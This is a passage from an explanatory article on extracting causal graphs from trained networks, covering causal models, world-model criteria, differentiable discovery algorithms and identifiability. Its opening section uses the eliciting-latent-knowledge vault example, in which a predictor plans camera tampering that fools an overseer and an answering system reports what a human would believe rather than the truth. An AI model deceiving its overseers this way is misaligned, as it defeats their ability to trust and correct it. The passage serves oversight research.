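# Can causal graphs be recovered from trained neural networks?

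## What it would mean for a trained network to contain a causal graph

Causal discovery is the part of statistics and machine learning that works out, from data, which variables in a system affect which others. The result is usually a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Some newer methods find the graph by gradient descent, which is also how engineers train neural networks. A network trained only to predict a system has to learn something about how that system behaves, so it may contain a causal graph of the system, and there may be a way to extract it. But the question of whether a network contains a causal graph can mean several things, and on one reading the answer is trivially yes.

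### A diamond, a camera and a predictor

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical vault that holds a diamond. A camera films the diamond, and an AI system runs the vault's machinery. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that uses the video so far and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to the owner.

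Three yes-or-no variables are enough to describe the problem. Let D = 1 if the diamond is in the vault, T = 1 if somebody has tampered with the camera so that it shows a picture of a diamond, and C = 1 if the camera image shows a diamond. D and T both affect C, and neither affects the other, so the causal graph is D → C ← T.

An overseer who sees only C will rate a plan that ends in a faked image as highly as one that ends in a safe diamond. But a predictor that correctly forecasts the faked image seems to "know" about the tampering, as Christiano and colleagues put it. An overseer who could read T out of the network would reject the plan. There is also a practical reason to look inside the network, since *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that language models often represent information that they don't express in their outputs.

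### The causal vocabulary

The standard kind of causal graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which means that no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. A DAG records which variables depend directly on which, and leaves out how. A structural causal model (SCM) adds the how: for each variable, a function of its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything outside the model. For the vault, take

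$$D = U_D, \qquad T = U_T, \qquad C = \max(D, T),$$

where the noise terms $U_D$ and $U_T$ are independent and equal 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.1. The numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, and the camera never glitches, so C needs no noise of its own.

An intervention, written do(X=x), sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes, while leaving every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the gas level affects the flame and the flame cooks the meat. Someone who pours kerosene on the grill and lights it sets the flame directly, which affects how the meat cooks but not the gas level. In the vault, cutting the video feed is do(C=0), and the probability that the diamond is there remains 90%. *Seeing* C = 0 on a working feed, by contrast, means the diamond is certainly gone.

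Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds once the third is known. Gas level and doneness are dependent, but the gas level tells a cook who can see the flame nothing more about doneness. In the vault example, by contrast, D and T start out independent and become dependent given C. When the image shows a diamond, the probability of tampering is 0.1/0.91, or about 11%. If the owner then opens the vault and finds it empty, tampering is certain. A variable like C, with two arrows pointing into it from variables that have no arrow between them, is called a collider.

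Different graphs can imply the same conditional independences, and those that do form a Markov equivalence class. The chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z are in the same class because in each, X and Z are dependent but become independent given Y. If every step in the grill example is slightly random, its logs fit equally well with a graph in which cooked meat causes flames. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (Hasan, Hossain and Gani, 2023) explains that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. The vault's graph is the only one in its class because of its collider.

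A graph is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. With records of D, T and C, the vault's graph is identifiable, but the grill's chain is not unless one assumes more about the form of the equations. Even the vault's graph is identifiable only if one assumes there are no hidden common causes. If they are possible, the same independences also fit a structure in which neither D nor T affects C.

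Another of those assumptions is faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the graph, and none from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose a heater takes its setting from an outdoor sensor. Cold weather cools the room directly and warms it through the heater. If the two effects cancel exactly, outdoor and indoor temperature are independent, and a method that relies on faithfulness will produce a graph in which the room drives the heater and nothing affects the room. In linear models, exact cancellation has probability zero. But Hasan and colleagues point out that faithfulness also fails in systems with deterministic relationships. A neural network's internal computation is normally such a system, so these methods may be unreliable when applied to it.

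### What training does, and three graphs

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers $a^{(l-1)}$ from the layer before and turns it into a new list,

$$a^{(l)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right),$$

where $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ are adjustable weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers by zero. The lists between input and output are the activations, or hidden states. They are new for every input, while the weights stay fixed once training is over. In gradient training, a program compares the network's prediction with the real image, calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this a great many times. D and T appear nowhere in the procedure. The owner never recorded them, and the error depends only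 on C. If the finished network carries an estimate of T, this is a by-product of learning to predict images.

We now need to distinguish three graphs. The *world graph*, D → C ← T, describes the vault and would be the same if no network existed.

A network's *computation graph* shows which parts feed which others, and it is a causal graph in the full technical sense. Bleher (2026) explains in *The Tangled Web They Weave* that in a plain feedforward network, the architecture is a DAG, each neuron's activation is a variable, and the weights supply the equations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the same construction for neural networks in general, paired with a distribution of inputs. So every network contains a causal graph by construction, even one with random weights that predicts nothing. Bleher notes that intervening on single neurons just reproduces the architecture.

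Richer structure among neurons is not necessarily a sign of learning either. Bleher mapped which *groups* of neurons jointly affect which others in small networks that sort points in the plane into four quadrants. The maps of trained networks had up to 365 elements, while those of networks Bleher wired by hand had at most 23. But networks with random weights had maps of similar size to the trained networks' maps, and for one architecture, five of the twelve random-weight maps were larger than the trained network's map for the same quadrant.

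The *represented graph* is a causal graph of the world that the network encodes and uses. For the vault, one pattern of activations would have to stand for D and another for T, and later computation would have to combine them into a predicted image in the way the vault itself does. The network might have no such graph, or its graph could be wrong, for example by having no node for tampering. Christiano and colleagues treat their predictor as doing inference in a tidy graph, but say that a real predictor would be messier, with heuristics and different kinds of models for different situations.

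The direction of the computation also doesn't show which way the arrows in the represented graph point. In the vault, the diamond affects the image. A predictor that uses earlier frames to estimate whether the diamond is there computes from image to diamond, the reverse of the causal direction, and then from diamond to the next image.

### Four claims

"The network contains a causal graph of the vault" can then mean any of these:

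1. Someone can compute the graph from the network's behaviour, by feeding it inputs and recording outputs.
2. Someone can decode the graph from its activations.
3. The network uses the graph to produce its predictions.
4. An overseer can put questions to the graph and get true answers.

Each claim would give an overseer more than the one before, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, a network might well use an encoding of T that no simple decoder can read. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways that neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists talk about representation into a similar series (a state carries information, the information is usable, the system uses it) and warns that these levels are not necessarily nested.

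The behaviour claim requires the least of the network's internal structure. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table. An outsider could reconstruct the rules of the game from the program's answers, but it seems unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game.

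Li and colleagues therefore define a world model in terms of the network's internal activations. Their set-up has a world W, an observation function α that turns the world into data X, and a network that maps X to an output Y. They cut the network at a hidden layer Z, so that $f_1$ maps X to Z and $f_2$ maps Z to Y. The candidate model M is a simplified picture of the world, here the pair (D, T). The function φ₁ maps the world to its true value in M, and g maps the activations at Z to a value in M. In practice g is usually a probe, a small model trained for this mapping. Both φ₁ and g must come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance, because an unrestricted g could extract almost any M from the activations.

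| Condition | Formal requirement | In the vault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model | $g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha = \varphi_1$ | A simple probe on the activations returns the true D and T |
| Learned | No equally simple function $h$ on X with $h = g \circ f_1$ | The same kind of probe on the raw input fails |
| Emergent | No equally simple function $h$ on Y with $h \circ f_2 = g$ | The same kind of probe on the predicted image fails |
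| Causal | $h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$ for some varying aspect $h$ of the output | The decoded D and T determine whether the predicted image shows a diamond |
| Causally complete | $f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$ | The decoded D and T determine every pixel |

Li and colleagues treat the equations as approximations, since real networks rarely compute anything exactly. They also allow for *local* world models, which hold only in some situations, and they suspect that general-purpose systems will have local models at best.

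The "learned" condition matters more than it may seem. Under mild conditions, a theorem by Takens guarantees that 2n + 1 successive one-number readings of a smooth n-dimensional system contain a faithful copy of its full state, so a video can hold the hidden state of a scene before any network processes it. The "emergent" condition also matters in the vault example. With the probabilities above, C differs from D only when the diamond is gone and the camera is faked, which happens 1% of the time. A probe that detected only the predicted image would score 99% on D but would be wrong in exactly the cases the overseer cares about.

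Decoding also leaves the third claim open, because a network may carry a variable that plays no part in its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites language models, which can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not need. The usual test is to change the activations and watch the output. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked the sentiment of the text. The network wrote negative text when that neuron was fixed at zero and positive text when it was fixed at one.

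However, the Li criteria cover only the state of the world, and the effects of actions are left to future work, so a network could satisfy them for D and T without encoding any arrows. Showing that a network represents the graph takes a more specific pattern of edits. Switching the network's internal estimate of D from "present" to "absent" should remove the diamond from the predicted image when its estimate of T is "no", but not when its estimate of T is "yes". Together, the edits should affect the prediction as do(D=0) and do(T=1) would affect the real camera.

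Even that is not enough for the fourth claim, because someone still has to turn the graph into answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes truthful answers from honest ones. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the world, and *honest* if it reports the most probable value under the agent's own model. A network whose represented graph has no node for tampering (T) cannot give a useful answer about T, however honest it is. A network that does represent T may still come with an answering system that reports what a human evaluator would believe after seeing the image. Those answers match the honest ones wherever the evaluator judges correctly, but differ when the vault is empty and the image is fake.

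## How causal graphs are learned by gradient descent

If the vault's owner had records of D, T and C, she could estimate the world graph from them without opening any network. One common approach scores each candidate graph by how well it fits the data, then searches for the one with the best score. The number of candidates grows faster than any exponential function, with 3 DAGs on two variables, 25 on three, 543 on four and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ on ten. The problem is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) puts the limit for exact methods at a few dozen variables. Faster methods change one arrow at a time, checking for cycles as they go, and can get stuck at a graph that no single change improves.

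Zheng and colleagues replaced this search with a problem that gradient methods can handle. Their algorithm, NOTEARS, gives every possible arrow a continuous weight, adjusts all the weights at once and uses a smooth constraint to rule out cycles.

### Turning "no cycles" into an equation

NOTEARS assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise:

$$X_j = \sum_i w_{ij} X_i + z_j.$$

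The weight $w_{ij}$ is the direct effect of $X_i$ on $X_j$, and a weight of zero means there is no arrow from $X_i$ to $X_j$. For d variables, the weights form a d × d matrix W, which describes a candidate graph of the world, not a layer of a neural network. Most choices of W give graphs with cycles, so the method needs a smooth function h(W) that equals zero exactly when the graph is acyclic.

The function comes from counting closed walks, which are sequences of arrows that end where they began. A graph has a cycle if and only if it has a closed walk. Suppose first that the matrix, now called B, contains only ones (arrow) and zeros (no arrow). The entry of $B^2$ in row i and column j counts the two-step routes from i to j, and the i-th diagonal entry of $B^k$ counts the closed walks of length k that start at i. The sum of these diagonal entries, called the trace and written tr $B^k$, therefore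 counts all closed walks of length k. The graph is acyclic exactly when this number is zero for every k.

Adding up the counts for all k would test every length at once, but in a graph with cycles the sum can be infinite. Dividing each count by k! keeps it finite and produces the series for the matrix exponential:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr} B^k}{k!} = \operatorname{tr} e^{B} - d.$$

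The d on the right removes the k = 0 term, which is the trace of the identity matrix. Real weights can be negative, and then a cycle with a negative product could cancel one with a positive product. Squaring each entry prevents this. With ∘ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the constraint is

$$h(W) = \operatorname{tr} e^{W \circ W} - d = 0, \qquad \nabla h(W) = \left(e^{W \circ W}\right)^{\top} \circ 2W.$$

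The entry for the arrow i → j in the constraint's gradient is $2w_{ij}$ times the total weight of all walks from j back to i. This entry is therefore nonzero only if the arrow is part of a cycle.

### The algorithm

Given n records of the d variables in a data matrix **X**, NOTEARS minimises

$$F(W) = \frac{1}{2n}\lVert \mathbf{X} - \mathbf{X}W \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}| \quad \text{subject to } h(W) = 0.$$

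The first term is the squared error from predicting each variable by its proposed causes. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours graphs with few arrows. To enforce the constraint, the algorithm uses a standard technique called the augmented Lagrangian, which turns one constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones:

1. Minimise $F(W) + \alpha h(W) + \frac{\rho}{2} h(W)^2$ over W, with the multiplier α and the penalty ρ held fixed. If h has not fallen by a set factor since the last round, raise ρ and minimise again.
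2. Increase α by ρh(W), so that any remaining cycles cost more in the next round.
3. Repeat until h(W) is below a tolerance such as 10⁻⁸. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues this usually took fewer than ten rounds.
4. Set every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold ω to zero.

An implementation of the full method takes about 50 lines of Python. The optimization problem is not convex, so the solver may find only a local optimum.

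Step 4 is cruder than the other steps because its fixed threshold deletes weak but real effects, as *On the Sparse DAG Structure Learning Based on Adaptive Lasso* (2022) points out. If the true weights are spread evenly between 0 and 2, about 15% of the arrows fall below a threshold of 0.3 and are at risk of being deleted. This problem doesn't show up in the usual simulations because they draw weights from ranges that exclude values near zero.

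### Two variables, worked through

Let a be the weight of X₁ → X₂ and b the weight of X₂ → X₁. Then

$$W \circ W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & a^2 \\ b^2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues ab and −ab. The trace of its exponential is $e^{ab} + e^{-ab}$, so

$$h = 2\cosh(ab) - 2, \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial a} = 2b \sinh(ab), \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial b} = 2a \sinh(ab).$$

Since cosh is 1 at zero and larger everywhere else, h is zero only when a = 0 or b = 0, meaning that at least one of the arrows is absent. At every such point sinh(ab) = 0, so both derivatives are also zero.

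To see why that matters, suppose the truth is X₂ = X₁ + noise, where X₁ and the noise are independent and each has variance 1. With unlimited data and no sparsity penalty, the loss is

$$F(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - 2b + 2b^2) + (2 - 2a + a^2)\right].$$

The first part is the error in predicting X₁ from X₂, and the second is the error in predicting X₂ from X₁. Without the constraint, the minimum is at a = 1, b = ½, where F = 0.75. This is a cycle, and it wins because each variable helps to predict the other. Among acyclic graphs, the best forward arrow (a = 1, b = 0) has F = 1 and the best backward arrow (a = 0, b = ½) has F = 1.25, so the constrained problem has the right answer. (It depends on the equal noise variances. With two variables, least squares makes the one with the lower variance the cause, so a change of units can reverse the arrow.)

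At a constrained minimum, the gradients of the loss and the constraint normally satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which require ∇F + λ∇h = 0 for some multiplier λ ≥ 0. At the correct answer, ∇F is (0, −1), because the loss could still fall if b rose above zero. But ∇h is (0, 0), so no λ satisfies the equation. Wei, Gao and Yu (2020) proved in *DAGs with No Fears* that the gradient of h vanishes at every acyclic W, so the KKT conditions fail at every acyclic solution unless the unconstrained optimum was already acyclic.

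In practice, NOTEARS gets close to a DAG but never reaches one. The total multiplier on ∇h is m = α + ρh. When m is large, the minimum has b ≈ 1/(2 + 2m), which shrinks as m grows but is positive for every finite m. Wei and colleagues say this is why the algorithm does not converge to an exactly acyclic graph even with ρ around 10¹⁶. Thresholding then removes the backward arrow.

They also studied a version of the constraint that uses absolute values, |W|, instead of squares. For two variables this gives h = 2cosh(√|ab|) − 2, which is roughly |ab| near zero. This function has a kink at b = 0, rising with slope |a| on either side, where the squared version is flat. In the example, any multiplier of at least 1 holds b at exactly zero. The KKT conditions for a smooth reformulation of this version hold at every local minimum. The absolute-value version was not the most accurate algorithm by itself,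 but a local search based on these conditions, which deletes, restores and reverses arrows, typically at least halved the errors of other methods when run on their output.

### Changing the score or the constraint

Least squares needs a hard constraint because, on its own, it prefers cycles. *On the Convergence of Continuous Constrained Optimization for Structure Learning* (2020) notes that for linear Gaussian DAGs with equal noise variances, the least-squares loss is the log-likelihood up to a constant. For a cyclic graph the likelihood has an extra term, which least squares leaves out. GOLEM, the method that Ng, Ghassami and Zhang (2020), in *On the Role of Sparsity and DAG Constraints for Learning Linear DAGs*, proposed, puts the term back. With equal noise variances, its score (lower is better, constants dropped) is

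$$\frac{d}{2}\log(\text{squared error}) - \log|\det(I - W)|.$$

The determinant is 1 for every DAG, so the second term affects the score only if the graph has cycles. In the two-variable example, the score is log F − log|1 − ab|. The cycle that had the best score under least squares now scores log 0.75 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.41, while the true graph scores 0 and the backward arrow scores 0.22.

However, a different cyclic model scores the same as the true one. With a = 3 and b = 2, F and |1 − ab| are both 5, so the score is again 0. With noise variance 5, this model generates exactly the same distribution as the true one. A small penalty on the size of the weights breaks the tie, since the weights add up to 5 in the cyclic model and 1 in the true one. GOLEM therefore adds the sparsity penalty and h(W) with fixed coefficients and solves a single unconstrained problem. Ng and colleagues ran it on graphs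 of up to 3,200 variables, though they still had to threshold the result and, if cycles remained, remove the weakest arrows until the graph had no cycles.

Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, kept the general score and changed the constraint. Dividing by k! makes long cycles almost invisible to h. A cycle through 13 variables, with every weight equal to 1, contributes only 1/12!, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is below the tolerance at which NOTEARS stops. DAGMA uses a log-determinant instead:

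$$h_s(W) = -\log\det(sI - W \circ W) + d \log s.$$

Its series divides the closed walks of length k by k rather than k!. With s = 1.001, the same 13-variable cycle scores about 4.3. For two variables the determinant is s² − a²b², so

$$h_s = -\log\left(1 - \frac{a^2b^2}{s^2}\right).$$

This is zero exactly when ab = 0, like the NOTEARS constraint, but it rises to infinity as |ab| approaches s. The formula is valid only when |ab| < s or, for d variables, when the largest eigenvalue of W∘W is below s in absolute value. Outside that range, a graph with cycles can have the same determinant as a DAG. For example, if s = 1 and W∘W has 2 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, both variables cause themselves, yet the determinant is 1, the same as for a DAG.

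DAGMA starts with all weights at zero, which is inside the boundary, and minimises μ × (score + sparsity penalty) + $h_s$ for a decreasing series of μ, such as 1, 0.1, 0.01. As μ shrinks, the acyclicity term dominates the objective. With two variables, gradient descent on that term reduces a² and b² at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant and only the smaller weight goes to zero. The score therefore has to make the correct weight the larger one before the acyclicity term dominates. The gradient of $h_s$ is still zero at every DAG, as with the constraint in NOTEARS, and the result is guaranteed to be acyclic only in the limit as μ goes to zero.

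### Neural networks as mechanisms

Effects in real systems are often nonlinear, in which case a single number $w_{ij}$ cannot describe an arrow. Two extensions of NOTEARS give each variable its own neural network, which predicts that variable from all the others. The extensions differ in how they compute an arrow's strength from the network's weights.

*Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues, 2019) introduced GraN-DAG, which follows every path through the network. The strength of a path is the product of the absolute weights along it, and the strength of the arrow i → j is the sum over all paths from input i to the outputs of network j. Suppose that input i feeds two hidden units with weights 0.5 and −2, and that these feed the output with weights 3 and 0. The strength is then 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 1.5. If the sum is zero, the input cannot affect the output,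 but a positive sum does not guarantee an effect, because the effects of two active paths may cancel. The matrix of strengths goes into the same matrix-exponential constraint.

Each network outputs the parameters of a probability distribution, such as the mean of a Gaussian, and training maximises the likelihood. Extra inputs never lower the best achievable likelihood on the training data, so overfitting adds false arrows. To counter this, Lachapelle and colleagues stop training when performance on held-out data no longer improves, then test which arrows are statistically significant.

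*Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs* (Zheng, Dan and colleagues, 2019) defines the strength of an arrow from $X_i$ to $X_j$ as the average size (the root mean square) of the partial derivative $\partial f_j / \partial X_i$, where $f_j$ is the function that predicts $X_j$. This is zero exactly when $f_j$ does not depend on $X_i$. The paper's method, NOTEARS-MLP, instead uses the norm of the first-layer weights attached to $X_i$, which is easier to calculate. If all of those weights are zero, $X_i has no influence on the output, however many layers follow. Using the weights this way does not restrict which functions the network can represent, because any network that does not depend on an input computes the same function as one whose first-layer weights for that input are all zero.

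Both methods can read a causal graph from trained weights because of how the networks are built and trained. Each network has one input for each named variable, and the training objective pushes unneeded connections towards zero and penalises cycles. By contrast, a predictor trained on the vault's video has no input for T, and nothing in its training pushes its weights towards a DAG.

### Using interventions

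Several graphs often fit passive records equally well, but experiments can distinguish between them. If an experimenter in the earlier two-variable system sets X₁ to values around 3 instead of 0, the mean of X₂ also moves to 3. A model with X₁ → X₂ needs no change, because X₂ still equals X₁ plus the same noise. In a model with X₂ → X₁, X₂ has no causes and the experimenter did not set it, so its distribution should have stayed the same, and no parameter setting of that model fits both the passive records and the experimental data.

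DCDI, from Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, builds this reasoning into the score. For interventions that cut a variable off from its causes completely, the score is

$$\sum_{k} \mathbb{E}_{X \sim p^{(k)}} \sum_{j \notin I_k} \log p_j(X_j \mid \text{parents of } X_j) - \lambda \times (\text{number of arrows}),$$

where k runs over the experiments (including one with no intervention), $p^{(k)}$ is the distribution of the data from experiment k, and $I_k$ is the set of variables that the experimenter set. Each variable keeps the same conditional distribution in every experiment that leaves it alone. If an intervention only weakens or alters a variable's dependence on its causes, DCDI learns a separate distribution for that variable in that experiment. It can also learn which variables an experiment affected when nobody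 recorded them.

DCDI represents the arrows separately from the mechanisms. It assigns a probability to every possible arrow. At each training step, it samples a graph from these probabilities and gives each network only the inputs that are parents in that graph. A yes-or-no sample has no useful derivative, so DCDI uses a smooth approximation to compute gradients. The acyclicity constraint applies to the matrix of probabilities and uses a matrix exponential, which takes time proportional to d³ to evaluate. Brouillard and colleagues tested DCDI on graphs of up to 100 variables.

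These methods also become numerically unstable on larger graphs, as *Stable Differentiable Causal Discovery* (Nazaret, Hong and colleagues, 2023) explains. The constraints in NOTEARS, GOLEM, DAGMA and DCDI are all weighted sums of traces of matrix powers, so each cycle contributes a term proportional to the product of its weights. For a cycle of 20 arrows, that product is about one millionth if every weight is 0.5 and about one million if every weight is 2. With the smaller weights, the penalty nearly disappears while the graph is still far from acyclic, and with the larger ones it can overwhelm the score.

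Their method, SDCD, uses the spectral radius of the matrix of arrow strengths, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It is zero exactly when the graph is a DAG. For a single cycle with equal weights, it equals that weight, 0.5 or 2 here, whatever the cycle's length. An earlier method used the same constraint for speed, since it can be computed in time proportional to d². Nazaret and colleagues added the stability analysis and a first stage that ignores cycles. In that stage, each variable's model learns which other variables help to predict it, and the program discards the rest. They prove that this removes no true arrows, because a direct cause still carries information about its effect when all the other variables are known. The second stage applies the acyclicity constraint to the remaining arrows. Together, the two stages scale to thousands of variables.

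Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *PACER*, dispensed with the constraint. Any list of the variables in order yields a DAG if arrows only ever point from earlier variables to later ones. PACER gives each variable a number $\theta_i$ that makes it tend to come early in the order, and each possible arrow a probability $p_{ij}$. To sample a graph, the program draws an order, draws the arrows independently, and keeps those that agree with the order. The chance that i → j appears is

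$$p_{ij} \cdot \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}.$$

The program scores a batch of sampled graphs with an interventional likelihood like DCDI's and shifts the parameters towards graphs that scored above average. For linear Gaussian mechanisms, the expected score has an exact formula, so no sampling is necessary. The program never produces a cyclic graph, its computation grows with d², and its output needs no thresholding. On one dataset of gene-editing experiments, a version with prior information about which genes regulate others matched DCDI's score in under a minute, while DCDI took nearly six hours.

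The trade-off is that PACER can represent only some probability distributions over graphs. If the data fit the chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z equally well, PACER cannot put half its probability on the order X, Y, Z and half on the reverse, because any θ that often puts X first and often puts Z first also makes orders such as X, Z, Y common. It tends to settle on one of the chains, and Viñas Torné and colleagues advise treating the output as one plausible graph out of several. PACER also assumes that interventions cut variables off completely from their causes and that there are no hidden common causes.

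### Predicting the graph in one pass

All of these algorithms start afresh with each dataset. AVICI, which Lorch, Sussex and colleagues introduced in *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (2022), moves the work into advance training. A simulator repeatedly draws a random causal graph, draws random mechanisms for it and generates a dataset, with or without interventions. A neural network takes the whole dataset as its input and outputs a probability $q_{ij}$ for every possible arrow. Because the simulator made the graph, the right answer G is available, with $G_{ij} = 1$ where there is an arrow and 0 elsewhere. Training minimises

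$$-\sum_{i \neq j}\left[G_{ij}\log q_{ij} + (1 - G_{ij})\log(1 - q_{ij})\right]$$

averaged over a very large number of simulated systems. For a new dataset, the trained network produces its answer in a single forward pass, with no further gradient steps.

The network alternates between attention across the records and attention across the variables, where attention lets each item in a set use information from the others. Reordering the records leaves the output unchanged, and reordering the variables reorders the output in the same way, so one network can handle datasets of different sizes. A penalty during training discourages cyclic outputs but does not exclude them.

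NOTEARS measures how well a graph's equations reproduce one dataset, without using the correct graph. AVICI instead learns from correct graphs, and its loss does not measure how well any equations fit the data. The loss is lowest when $q_{ij}$ equals the probability of the arrow given the dataset, under the simulator's mix of systems. If the simulator produces X₁ → X₂ and X₂ → X₁ equally often and the data cannot distinguish them, the best output is 0.5 for each. But these separate probabilities don't show that exactly one of the arrows is present. CSIvA, a similar system from *Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (Ke, Chiappa and colleagues, 2022), predicts the arrows one at a time, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones.

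Other methods state their assumptions as equations, while AVICI's assumptions are built into its simulator. A user who suspects that a NOTEARS model is wrong can test its equations on held-out data. AVICI returns probabilities for arrows but no equations, so it can be confident about a dataset unlike anything in the simulator, and the user has no fitted model to check those probabilities against.

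## When data determine the graph: identifiability results

A graph learner with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser can still return the wrong graph, because two graphs can generate exactly the same data. The two-variable system from the previous section is an example, once both of its noise terms are Gaussian:

$$X \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \qquad Y = X + N, \qquad N \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

Y has variance 2, and its covariance with X is 1. Now reverse the arrow, so that Y comes first and X depends on it:

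$$Y \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 2), \qquad X = 0.5\,Y + M, \qquad M \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 0.5).$$

X again has variance 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1, and the covariance is again 0.5 × 2 = 1. Means, variances and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so no amount of observational data can distinguish the two models. An experiment can, because under do(Y=2) the mean of X is 0 in the first model, where Y has no effect on X, and 1 in the second.

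The chain X → Y → W, the reversed chain X ← Y ← W and the fork X ← Y → W also imply different experimental results. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) shows that in a linear Gaussian chain X → Y → W with coefficients b and c, raising X by one unit raises W by bc on average, but under the other two graphs it has no effect on W.

So any theorem that identifies the graph has to assume something that rules out the reverse model, or else use data from experiments.

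### Assumptions that break the tie

**Equal noise variances.** The noise terms in the reverse model above have variances 2 and 0.5, so anyone who knows that the two variances are equal can reject it. Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, proved that equal noise variances identify the graph of a linear Gaussian system of any size, provided that there are no hidden common causes. As Ni explains, a variable with no causes has only the noise variance σ², and every other variable has σ² plus whatever its causes contribute, so the variable with the lowest variance has no causes. Subtracting its contribution from the others allows the same argument to find the next variable in the order.

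This argument works without assuming faithfulness. Peters and Bühlmann simulated a system in which $X_1$ affects $X_3$ directly and through $X_2$, and the two effects cancel exactly, as in the heater example. Two standard methods that rely on conditional independences returned the same wrong graph in all 100 runs, while a search that assumed equal variances found the correct graph every time.

However, the assumption depends on the units, which is why a change of units can reverse the arrow in NOTEARS. Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Role of Entropy-Based Loss for Learning Causal Structure*, derived the exact condition under which least squares picks the wrong direction for a linear pair Y = αX + N:

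$$\alpha^2 < 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(N)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

Suppose someone records Y in a unit twice as large. Then α is 0.5 and the noise variance is 0.25, so the condition holds (0.25 < 0.75). The total squared error is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for the true direction and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the reverse, so least squares now selects the reverse. Standardising both variables to variance 1, a common preprocessing step, makes the two directions tie at 1.5.

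**Non-Gaussian noise.** Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, showed that a linear system with non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes has an identifiable graph. The model is known as LiNGAM. It uses the fact that in a correct model, the noise is independent of the cause. In the reverse model, the noise is whatever remains of X after subtracting 0.5Y:

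$$M = X - 0.5(X + N) = \tfrac{1}{2}(X - N), \qquad Y = X + N.$$

M and Y are uncorrelated, but both are built from X and N. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem implies that two such mixtures can be independent only if X and N are both Gaussian. For example, let X and N each be +1 or −1 with equal probability. When Y = 2, both are +1, so M = 0. When Y = 0, they have opposite signs, so M is +1 or −1. The size of M, the reverse model's "noise", therefore depends on Y, the supposed cause, which violates the model's assumption that the two are independent.

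*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) proves that the whole model is identifiable if at most one noise term is Gaussian. But Ni warns that noise close to Gaussian gives little information about direction in a finite sample. An algorithm also has to use this information. Chen and colleagues ran NOTEARS on linear data with uniform and Gumbel noise, where the direction is identifiable. Its accuracy still depended on the causal strength and the noise variances, because its least-squares loss does not depend on the shape of the noise distribution.

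**Nonlinear additive noise.** Suppose Y = X² + N. When Y is 9, X is probably near 3 or −3, and when Y is 0, X is near 0. No reverse model of the form X = g(Y) + noise fits this, because its noise would need two peaks for some values of Y and one for others. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) quotes a theorem by Zhang and Hyvärinen that, under smoothness conditions, the pairs with a reverse model fall into five classes, the first of which is the linear Gaussian pair. If the function takes the same value at two different inputs, as X² does, the direction is always identifiable.

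The restriction to *additive* noise is essential. If noise can enter in any way, both directions always fit, because the same joint distribution can be produced by drawing Y from its own distribution and then using an independent random number to draw X from its distribution given Y. A learner whose neural networks can represent any conditional distribution therefore can't use passive data to determine the direction. Predicting one variable accurately from the other doesn't settle the direction either. Ni points out that a reverse regression may do this and still leave residuals that depend on the input.

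**Interventions.** With experimental data, none of these restrictions on the equations is necessary. For the Gaussian pair, randomising Y and checking whether X responds is enough. Brouillard and colleagues proved a general result for the score that their method DCDI maximises. The best-scoring graph is equivalent to the true one, in the sense that the experiments in the dataset can't distinguish them, if the following hold:

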